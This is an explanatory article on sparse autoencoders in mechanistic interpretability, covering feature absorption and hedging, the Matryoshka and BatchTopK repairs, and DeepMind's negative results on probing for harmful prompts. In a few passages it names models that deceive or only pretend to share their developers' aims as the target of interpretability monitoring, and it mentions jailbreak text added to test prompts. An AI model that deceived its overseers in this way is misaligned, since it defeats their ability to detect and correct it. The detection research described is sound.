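# The debate over whether to repair sparse autoencoders or move on from them

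## What sparse autoencoders do and how their latents go wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that people can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. SAEs became one of the field's most popular tools after 2023, and within about a year researchers had found several ways they go wrong. Some researchers then set out to repair the training method, chiefly with variants called BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Others thought the effort was better spent elsewhere, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research after simpler methods had outperformed its SAEs. Whether repair makes sense depends a good deal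 on what the defects are and what causes them.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. This list is a vector, with a direction and a length in a space that has one dimension per number. Any information the model has computed about the token by that layer, such as that it is French or inside a quotation, must be in the vector.

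The obvious place to look is the single neuron, a hidden unit in the model's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. This works well enough in some image-recognition networks, where one neuron fires for curves and another for dog heads. Neurons in language models looked much harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that one is active.

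The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore hold more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own direction rather than its own neuron. The concepts then interfere, because one active concept registers faintly as several others. There is little interference when concepts are rare, because few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it fitted in more features, with some overlap between them. The claim that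 real language models do the same was an inference from these tiny networks, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about what would carry over.

If superposition hides a model's features, the remedy is to find the directions that represent them. Elhage and colleagues wanted to find all of them for safety reasons. They hoped to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive, and a full list of its features would permit claims such as "no feature for deception takes part in these computations". It might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Both uses require a list without gaps. Bricken and colleagues later conjectured that an idealized set of features exists and that an unlimited search would return it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe the goal as "a unique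 and complete list of atomic features" and doubt that SAEs can achieve it.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE looks for the directions with two layers. Write x for an activation vector of n numbers. The encoder computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = Df + a.

E is a matrix with m rows and n columns, b is a list of m constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f, has one entry for each of the SAE's m units, which are called latents, and fᵢ is the strength at which latent i fires. The number of latents, m, is the dictionary size, which is usually much larger than n. D is a matrix with n rows and m columns, and its i-th column, dᵢ, is the direction that latent i stands for. To get the rebuilt activation, x̂, the SAE multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's strength and adds the results to a, a vector of n constants.

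Training adjusts E, D, a and b to minimize a loss. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Monosemanticity*, averaged over the training tokens, is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The sum in the second term is the L1 penalty, which penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength, and the constant λ sets the penalty's weight. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the latent's direction. Without it, training could lower the penalty without changing anything else, by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to match. Some later designs drop the penalty and directly limit L0, the average number of latents active on one token. TopK SAEs, for instance, keep only the K most active latents and set the others to zero.

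SAE training uses no concept labels, and the loss doesn't measure meaning directly. Sparsity serves as a proxy, on the assumption that only a few features matter on any given token and that a decomposition into few parts therefore has a good chance of finding them.

Early results were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. No single neuron did anything similar. Templeton and colleagues later trained SAEs of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and for security flaws in code. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

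However, the evidence mostly showed that the concept is present when a latent fires, which is fairly easy to check. It is harder to check that the latent fires whenever the concept is present, and Templeton and colleagues reported having more difficulty with this. There was already a hint of trouble in 2023, when the Arabic latent did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places.

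### Splitting, absorption and composition

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which latents differ from the concepts they should capture.

In feature splitting, a general concept breaks up into narrower latents as the dictionary grows. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation marks, where a larger one has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks and none for punctuation in general. Each narrow latent is readable, but the model may well use the general concept, which is now present only as a component shared by several directions. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Splitting is not always a loss, since one of the three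 latents marked base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not expected to find in the model.

Feature absorption is worse because it is harder to notice. A general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent now covers. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a latent for female names that fires on Mary, Jane and Sarah but not on Lily, because Lily has its own latent. They found this pattern in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired consistently on "she", "girl" and names including Lily, but its counterpart in an SAE with 1,000 latents did not fire on Lily. Anyone who looked only at that latent's strongest examples would label it "female words" and miss the exception.

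In feature composition, two independent concepts merge into a single latent, such as "red triangle". Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, with two active on each coloured shape. A larger dictionary can use nine latents, one for each pairing, so that only one has to be active. Leask and colleagues found something similar in a real model, where a latent for "Einstein" could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

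The early evidence from toy models that SAE latents combine separate features is weaker than it first appeared. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on artificial colour-and-shape pairs and obtained latents for the pairs. A commenter pointed out that in the first dataset the colour and shape in each pair always appeared together and at equal strength, so the pairs described the data at least as naturally as their parts did. One of the authors agreed. Calling a latent "composed" therefore requires an independent reason to think that the model represents the parts rather than the pair.

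### Why the loss rewards absorption

A small calculation shows that absorption is the better solution under the SAE's training objective. Let p and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where p represents a parent concept ("starts with S") and c represents a child concept (the word "short"). The child never occurs without the parent, so the only inputs are p and p + c.

A dictionary without absorption has a parent latent with direction p and a child latent with direction c. It rebuilds the inputs p and p + c perfectly, and both latents are active on p + c. An absorbing dictionary keeps the parent latent's direction at p but gives the child latent the direction p + c. The child latent can then rebuild p + c by itself, provided that the parent latent is off. The encoder turns the parent latent off by scoring inputs along p − c, which gives p a score of 1 and p + c a score of 1 − 1 = 0.

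| Input | Honest dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| p | parent active, penalty 1 | parent active, penalty 1 |
| p + c | parent and child active, penalty 2 | child active, penalty √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The penalties omit the common factor λ. Reconstruction error is zero throughout the table, so the loss depends only on the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the dictionary in which the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short".

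Training moves in small steps, so it also matters whether there is a downhill path from one dictionary to the other. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named the defect, proves that there is. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with the parent latent reading along p − δc and the child latent writing c + δp. On the input p + c, the parent fires at strength 1 − δ and the child at strength 1. The output is (1 − δ)p + c + δp, which equals p + c for every δ, while the total activity, 2 − δ, falls steadily as δ rises. The paper's penalty leaves out the lengths of the directions. Including them makes the penalty (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls the whole way, from 2 to 1.41.

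Chanin and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial data with four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent), the parent latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features cleanly. The effect persisted in weaker form when the child appeared on its own 5% of the time: the parent latent fired at only 0.67 when the child was present, against 1.00 when the parent appeared alone. The effect doesn't depend on an L1 penalty, since it also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, where absorption frees an active latent to represent something else.

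### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, a concept with a known right answer for every token. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to name first letters and recorded its activations at each word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, on these activations. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

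No SAE matched the probes. One latent at layer 3 looked like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and 1 is perfect). But it did not fire on the token "short", and a latent for the word "short" fired instead. That latent's direction was only weakly aligned with the S probe (its cosine similarity was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's), but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

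The model was using that contribution. Chanin and colleagues ablated latents, setting each to zero, and measured how far the model's score for the right letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong ones. Ablating the "short" latent had an effect above 6, while the effect for every other latent was well below 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

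They measure how often this happens with the absorption rate. First they find the latents that together track a letter, adding a latent only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps harmless splits, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption. Next they collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are inactive. They ablate the latents that are active on those tokens, and count an absorption when the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0. The rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

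Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, including some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose as dictionary size increased and as L0 fell. They chose the thresholds for their measure by inspection, but the measure is conservative because it misses cases where the parent latent fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point attention has moved the letter information to another token.

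Spelling is convenient to study because nearly every word token can be sorted by its first letter, which makes for an unusually clean hierarchy. The experiment showed that a latent can look right on inspection and still miss cases for no visible reason, which is a problem if the latent is meant to serve as an alarm. It did not measure how often latents for deception or bias would miss cases in this way.

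### Why larger dictionaries make things worse

Larger SAEs reach a lower training loss, as Templeton and colleagues confirmed, and they pick up concepts that smaller ones lack. But they also have more room for absorption and composition, both of which the sparsity constraint rewards. Absorption requires a specific latent, so an SAE too small to have one for "short" can't have that latent absorb the letter S. Composition requires extra latents, since ten colours and ten shapes take twenty latents if represented separately and a hundred if each pair has its own.

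Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that a wider SAE may spend its new latents on common combinations before rare concepts, if the combinations are frequent enough for the gain in sparsity to outweigh the error from leaving out the rare concepts. Leask and colleagues later provided a test by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried new information. Others made it worse, because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. By Bussmann and colleagues' account of these results, only about a third of the latents are new when the dictionary doubles. The rest represent the same information more sparsely. Both kinds lower the loss, so a falling loss doesn't show that the latents have become more faithful.

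A smaller dictionary has its own problems. It leaves some concepts unrepresented, and it worsens hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a correlated concept that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* (2025) traces this defect to the reconstruction term of the loss. Researchers have therefore tended to train SAEs of several sizes and evaluate each, which takes a lot of compute and still leaves them choosing between errors. Chanin and colleagues concluded that no setting of size or sparsity would solve absorption. Bussmann and colleagues were more hopeful, inferring that the fault lies in the training objective, which researchers can change.

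## The case for repair: BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

Researchers have changed SAE training either to reconstruct activations more accurately at a given L0 or to learn latents that match the model's concepts more closely. These aims can conflict, because an SAE with a lot of feature absorption can still score well on the usual measures. BatchTopK SAEs are designed for accurate reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs give up a little of that accuracy for better latents, and the case for repairing SAEs depends mainly on them.

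### TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

The L1 penalty grows with a latent's strength, so training pushes activations below the strength that would give the best reconstruction. TopK SAEs avoid this because they have no such penalty, but they give every token exactly k latents, regardless of how much information it carries. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that if changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" activates a new latent, another latent therefore has to switch off.

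JumpReLU SAEs let the number of active latents vary. Each latent has its own threshold, learned during training, and any activation below it becomes zero. A penalty on L0 keeps the number of active latents down. Researchers can control L0 only indirectly, through the penalty's weight, so they may have to train several SAEs to get the L0 they want.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let the number of active latents vary between tokens while directly controlling the average. BatchTopK pools the activations from a batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k largest. Suppose that k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, with activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on the first and 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 0.4 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three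 latents and the second gets one. The average is still two per token, but BatchTopK keeps the activation of 3 instead of the 0.4.

With this selection, the result for one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. That would be awkward when the SAE is in use, so a fixed threshold replaces the selection after training. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. The batch in the example would contribute 2 to this average.

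Bussmann and colleagues compared the three designs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 and 64. They measured reconstruction error and also fed the rebuilt activations back into the language model to see how much worse its next-token predictions became. BatchTopK generally beat TopK on both measures. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k but did less damage to the predictions only at k = 16. The number of active latents in the BatchTopK SAEs varied widely between tokens, with some tokens activating only one and others more than 80.

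None of this shows that the latents have cleaner meanings. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability directly and expected it to resemble that of TopK SAEs. BatchTopK also does not remove the incentive for absorption.

### The Matryoshka loss

Noa Nabeshima and a group led by Bart Bussmann independently devised Matryoshka SAEs in late 2024, and both named them after the Russian nesting dolls. They published a joint paper in March 2025. The method trains several SAEs of increasing size at once, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones.

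Choose sizes s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, where the last is the full dictionary size. For each size s, let x̂⁽ˢ⁾ be the activation rebuilt from the first s latents alone, plus the usual constant vector. The loss is

L = Σₛ ‖x − x̂⁽ˢ⁾‖² + αL_aux,

where the sum runs over all the sizes and L_aux is an auxiliary term that discourages latents from going permanently inactive. Sparsity comes from BatchTopK or from an L1 penalty on each reconstruction. The earliest latents appear in every term of the sum, and the last ones appear only in the term for the full dictionary. The early latents must therefore rebuild the activation tolerably well without help, which favours general concepts. Later latents can specialize.

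The earlier example, in which the inputs are p (the parent concept alone) and p + c (parent and child together), shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first prefix (the smallest nested dictionary) contains only the parent latent, with direction p, and the full dictionary also contains the child latent. An absorbing SAE turns the parent latent off on the input p + c. The full dictionary can still rebuild the input perfectly, but the first prefix outputs nothing, and its squared error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. If the parent latent stays on, the first prefix outputs p and the error is ‖c‖² = 1, so absorption now adds 1 to the loss.

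That increase in loss has to outweigh the sparsity penalty that absorption saves. With an L1 penalty on both reconstructions, keeping the parent latent on adds about 1.59λ to the penalty, so the dictionary without absorption has the lower loss as long as λ is below about 0.63. The protection also requires a prefix boundary between the parent and child latents. If both are in the first prefix, the child latent can reconstruct p + c there too, and absorption lowers the loss again.

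### Tests of Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data whose true features were known. Twenty features formed a tree, and a child could appear only when its parent did. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, parent latents stopped firing when their children appeared, but in a Matryoshka SAE of the same size they kept firing, and the latents' directions matched the true features with only slight overlap. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words that also fired on "Lily" and "Sue", and a separate latent for each name.

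The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and used BatchTopK to set the average L0. Bussmann and colleagues compared them with six other designs on SAEBench, a public suite of SAE tests that some of the researchers had helped build.

The two SAEs differed most in absorption. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE's latents also showed less composition. To measure this, the researchers trained small SAEs on the latents' directions and checked how much of the variance a few shared parts could explain. The result was 55% for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka.

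Several SAEBench tests check whether latents isolate a concept well enough to act on it:

- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which, for example, every nurse is female. Researchers ablate the latents for gender and check whether the classifier now judges profession correctly.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** ablates the latents for one category and checks that the classifier for that category gets worse while the classifiers for other categories do not.
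- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on a few selected latents, across 35 tasks such as recognizing a language or a profession.

Matryoshka SAEs beat all six alternatives on the first two tests. On sparse probing, they were the best at low L0 and beat BatchTopK at every L0. These results compare SAEs only with each other, so they don't show whether any SAE is the right tool for such tasks.

The results for dictionary size matter most for the argument about repair. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The other designs often got worse as the dictionary grew, while the Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost every measure. If this pattern holds more widely, researchers no longer have to choose between covering more concepts and keeping the general ones intact.

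The Matryoshka SAE's drawbacks were modest. At an L0 of 40, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, against 72% for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's output. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses, but they did not test this explanation separately. On small models trained to play board games, where researchers know which features to expect, Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage and did slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues point out that those models have only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 is a large share of their capacity.

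The evidence looked more mixed in December 2024, when Bussmann, Leask and Nanda first described their version. They reported a similar fall in absorption, from about 0.29 to 0.03, but ambiguous results on sparse probing. Later groups of latents scored slightly lower on an automated interpretability test, in which a language model describes latents and predicts when they fire, but the differences were small enough to be noise. In the March paper, Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK on sparse probing and about the same on automated interpretability. The two experiments used different layers and dictionary sizes, which may explain the change.

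Bussmann and colleagues attributed these defects to the training objective rather than to SAEs themselves. They added that other problems with SAEs might have similarly simple solutions, which made further research promising. The experiments support the first claim well for absorption, because changing the loss removed about nine-tenths of it with the same data and the same kind of model. The second claim is an extrapolation from one success, and it depends on whether the new loss removes a defect or replaces it with another.

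### The hedging objection

*Feature Hedging*, by David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, argues that Matryoshka SAEs swap feature absorption for another problem, feature hedging. The Matryoshka loss relies on the first prefix to learn a clean parent latent. But that prefix is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs tend to mix components of correlated features into a single latent.

In the p and c example, suppose that half the inputs are p and half are p + c, and that the first prefix has one latent and no constant vector. If the latent's direction is p, the error is 0 on p and 1 on p + c, for an average of 0.5. The best single direction is the leading eigenvector of the inputs' second-moment matrix, about 0.85p + 0.53c, which gives errors of 0.28 and 0.11, for an average of 0.19. The first prefix's loss alone is therefore lowest when the "starts with S" latent contains a good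 deal of "short". The full dictionary's loss pulls the direction back towards p, because p and c together reconstruct both inputs exactly, so a trained Matryoshka SAE should hedge less than this.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a single-latent SAE on data in which the child accompanied the parent 20% of the time. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the child never appears without the parent, so including it does not make the latent fire more often. When two concepts were merely correlated, a strong enough penalty removed the hedging. When they tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative component of the other concept regardless of the penalty.

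To look for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been standing in for a concept that now had its own latent, its direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. In one case, the existing latent that shifted most along a new latent for CSS stylesheets was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Across SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. The smallest prefix in the main Matryoshka experiment had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was far worse.

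The same researchers proposed a partial remedy. Absorption subtracts the child feature from the parent latent's encoder direction, while hedging adds it, so the two errors can cancel if the prefixes have the right weights in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner prefix a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five nested sizes and gave each prefix about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. Over ten training runs, this beat both an ordinary SAE and an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE on targeted probe perturbation, splitting and sparse probing, and absorption stayed low. However, spurious correlation removal improved with heavier weights on the small prefixes, and the researchers could not explain why.

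Bussmann and colleagues had found a similar trade-off. When they gave the smaller prefixes less weight in the loss, the language model's predictions suffered less, but absorption rose. Researchers can therefore adjust the balance between the errors, but *Feature Hedging* also shows that one set of weights cannot always balance every parent and child at once. The paper predicts that hedging will persist as long as SAEs have fewer latents than the model has concepts, which it says is almost certainly the case even for very large SAEs. This is a reason to doubt that Matryoshka SAEs can be a complete fix, but they achieved their gains on SAEBench despite whatever hedging they contained.

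### Later repairs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, tried to prevent absorption without nesting. They add a penalty for each latent i and the latent j whose direction is most similar to it:

ρ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖).

Here ρ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, with negative values set to zero, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over a whole batch. In a batch with 90 inputs p and 10 inputs p + c, the ordinary L1 penalty is 110 for the honest dictionary and about 104 for the absorbing one, so it favors absorption. The bracketed sum is lower for the honest dictionary, at about 13.2 compared with 14.0 for the absorbing one. The factor ρ² widens this gap because it is zero for the honest dictionary, whose two directions are perpendicular, and 0.5 for the absorbing one.

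Jin and colleagues trained five SAEs of each kind on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The averages were as follows.

| Method | Absorption rate | Similarity between latents | Fidelity of model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

Similarity between latents is a sign of composition, so lower is better. Fidelity measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's output replaces the original activations, and 1 is perfect. C2R removed about two-thirds of the absorption without reducing fidelity. Jin and colleagues say C2R had the lowest absorption in these runs, but Matryoshka's was lower in their own results. The order was the same on Llama-3-8B. C2R was lower than Matryoshka only on Qwen3-8B, where every method's rate was below 0.01. Matryoshka also scored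 higher than C2R on spurious correlation removal (0.117 against 0.105) and targeted probe perturbation (0.037 against 0.023), and BatchTopK scored far lower than both. The Matryoshka row matters at least as much to the case for repair as the C2R row, because it shows that a separate team reproduced the large fall in absorption with SAEs it trained itself.

SAEs trained separately on the same model also tend to learn different latents, so an interpretation of one SAE may not apply to another. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a core of latents that stays useful. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, kept the latents that contributed most to the language model's predictions, and trained again with those latents' encoder directions fixed. After seven rounds they had a core of 197 latents. New SAEs built around this core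 had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and were better at changing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others. However, their automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0, and finding the core took several full training runs. A latent with a fixed encoder direction may also behave differently each time, because its threshold and decoder direction can still change.

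Theoretical work in *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that nesting may preserve general concepts but lose specific ones. The paper considers k children of one parent that are active together, each with a distinctive component of size α. Using a latent for every child incurs a sparsity penalty of λk and leaves no error. Using only a parent latent incurs a penalty of λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it gives the lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 2α² for two children. If the parent latent is already in place, as Matryoshka training encourages, each child latent adds a penalty of λ and removes an error of α², so it stops reducing the loss once λ reaches α². The SAE would then drop specific detail at a lower sparsity penalty than it otherwise would. *HiPACE* presents the Matryoshka threshold as a heuristic. It also uses "absorption" for the loss of the children,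 rather than for gaps in the parent latent, so its findings don't bear directly on the absorption rates above.

Google DeepMind used the Matryoshka loss in *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), a large public release of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the release covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The product page, *Gemma Scope*, credits Matryoshka training with helping SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws". So a team that had cut back its SAE research still judged the repair good enough to build into the tools it released.

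## The case for moving on: DeepMind's negative results and the replies

In March 2025, the month the joint Matryoshka paper came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was cutting back its SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the reasons in an informal research update, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Its eight authors included Neel Nanda, who had also worked on repairing SAEs, co-writing the BatchTopK paper and an early description of Matryoshka SAEs.

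### Why the team wanted a practical test

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. The DeepMind team saw that latents have far more structure than chance would produce, but that the latents active on an arbitrary sentence often have no crisp explanation. It doubted that researchers could fix every defect and was unsure whether a true set of concepts exists.

SAEs might still be useful without finding such a set. A rough picture of a model's internals could be enough to reveal that the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with problems that hard, they should already make something new possible. To find out, they picked a downstream task, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs with well-implemented simple methods. Even nearly matching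 those methods would have counted in the SAEs' favour, provided they worked in a clearly different way.

A repair in the same update shows why the team wanted such a test. Some latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and are hard to interpret. An L0 penalty does not specifically discourage them, because it depends only on the average firing rate. Two latents that fire on 40% and 2% of tokens receive the same penalty as two that each fire on 21%. The team added a term based on the square of each latent's firing rate, which is nearly twice as large for the uneven pair. The added term removed most of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. It also tended to improve automated interpretability scores when the team weighted each latent by how often it fires.

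The team still could not say whether the new SAEs were better. The removed latents might have represented something real that nobody knew how to interpret, or training might have split each one into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret. The team had not tested the new SAEs on a downstream task, and the usual measures could not settle the question.

### The harmful-intent experiment

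The team's main test was detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused. Linear probes learn from labelled examples, unlike SAEs, so the team expected the probes to do better on data like the training data. It hoped that SAEs would do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data. A linear probe puts a weight on every dimension of the activation, so it can use many faint patterns that separate the training examples only by chance. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents, and if those stood for concepts such as danger or violence, the probe would be less able to learn such patterns.

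The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks (text meant to bypass a model's safety training) to some of the harmful prompts and by putting harmful-looking text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count the words in it. The OOD set drew on other datasets, including one of prompts that sound toxic but are not, and included two jailbreaks and two kinds of innocent request not used in training. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

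The team scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set.

Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. With five or more latents, the sparse probes came close to the linear probe, and with about 20 they fitted the training set and handled new examples of the same kind. The team had predicted that the sparse probes would hold up better than the linear probe on the OOD set, but the sparse probes' performance dropped there while the linear probe's barely changed.

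One possible cause was the SAEs' training data. The SAEs that DeepMind had released for its chat models had been trained only on general text formatted as user prompts, not on the models' replies in conversation, so they might have lacked latents for concepts that matter in chat. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

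The team also trained linear probes on the activations that the SAEs had reconstructed. Performance was 0.0018 lower than with a probe on the original activations on test data from the training distribution, and 0.048 lower on the OOD set. Fine-tuning the SAEs reduced the OOD drop only to 0.039. The SAEs had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the sparse probes' failure:

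- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test.
- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts in a muddled form.
- The SAEs may have missed some of those concepts altogether.
- The latents may represent accidental patterns in the data as well as they represent the real signal, so that restricting a probe to a few latents gives no protection.

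They guessed that the gap had a mixture of causes. Better training could help with muddled or missing concepts, but not if the model itself has no compact representation of harmful intent. The experiment used SAEs from the original Gemma Scope release, which predates the Matryoshka loss, so it can't show how much of the gap that loss, the most successful repair, would have closed. The linear probe's near-perfect score also left almost no room for any method to beat it.

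A commenter on the update thought the comparison was unfair. The experimenters had chosen a human concept and labelled examples of it, and a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a direction that matches given labels. An SAE might instead have found the model's own version of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. In that case the latent would match the labels less well but reflect the model's concept more accurately. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether latents capture what the model uses, but it would not show that SAEs are good at detecting harmful prompts, which was the use the team had tested.

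### The wider case against SAEs

The team called its probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Its decision also relied on other groups' work. Farrell and colleagues had reported negative results on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), and Wu and colleagues had reported them on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAE probes rarely beat other probes across a wide range of datasets, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour.

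Some results were more favourable to SAEs. Anthropic researchers found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when they took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues found that this step made little difference in their own experiment, perhaps because the model gathers information about harmful intent at the end of the user's message. They also saw promise in using SAEs to audit models and to suggest hypotheses about labelled text. But most of the successes that included a proper comparison with simpler methods seemed niche or contrived to them. In one, the concept was whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text), which is probably easy for an SAE to capture.

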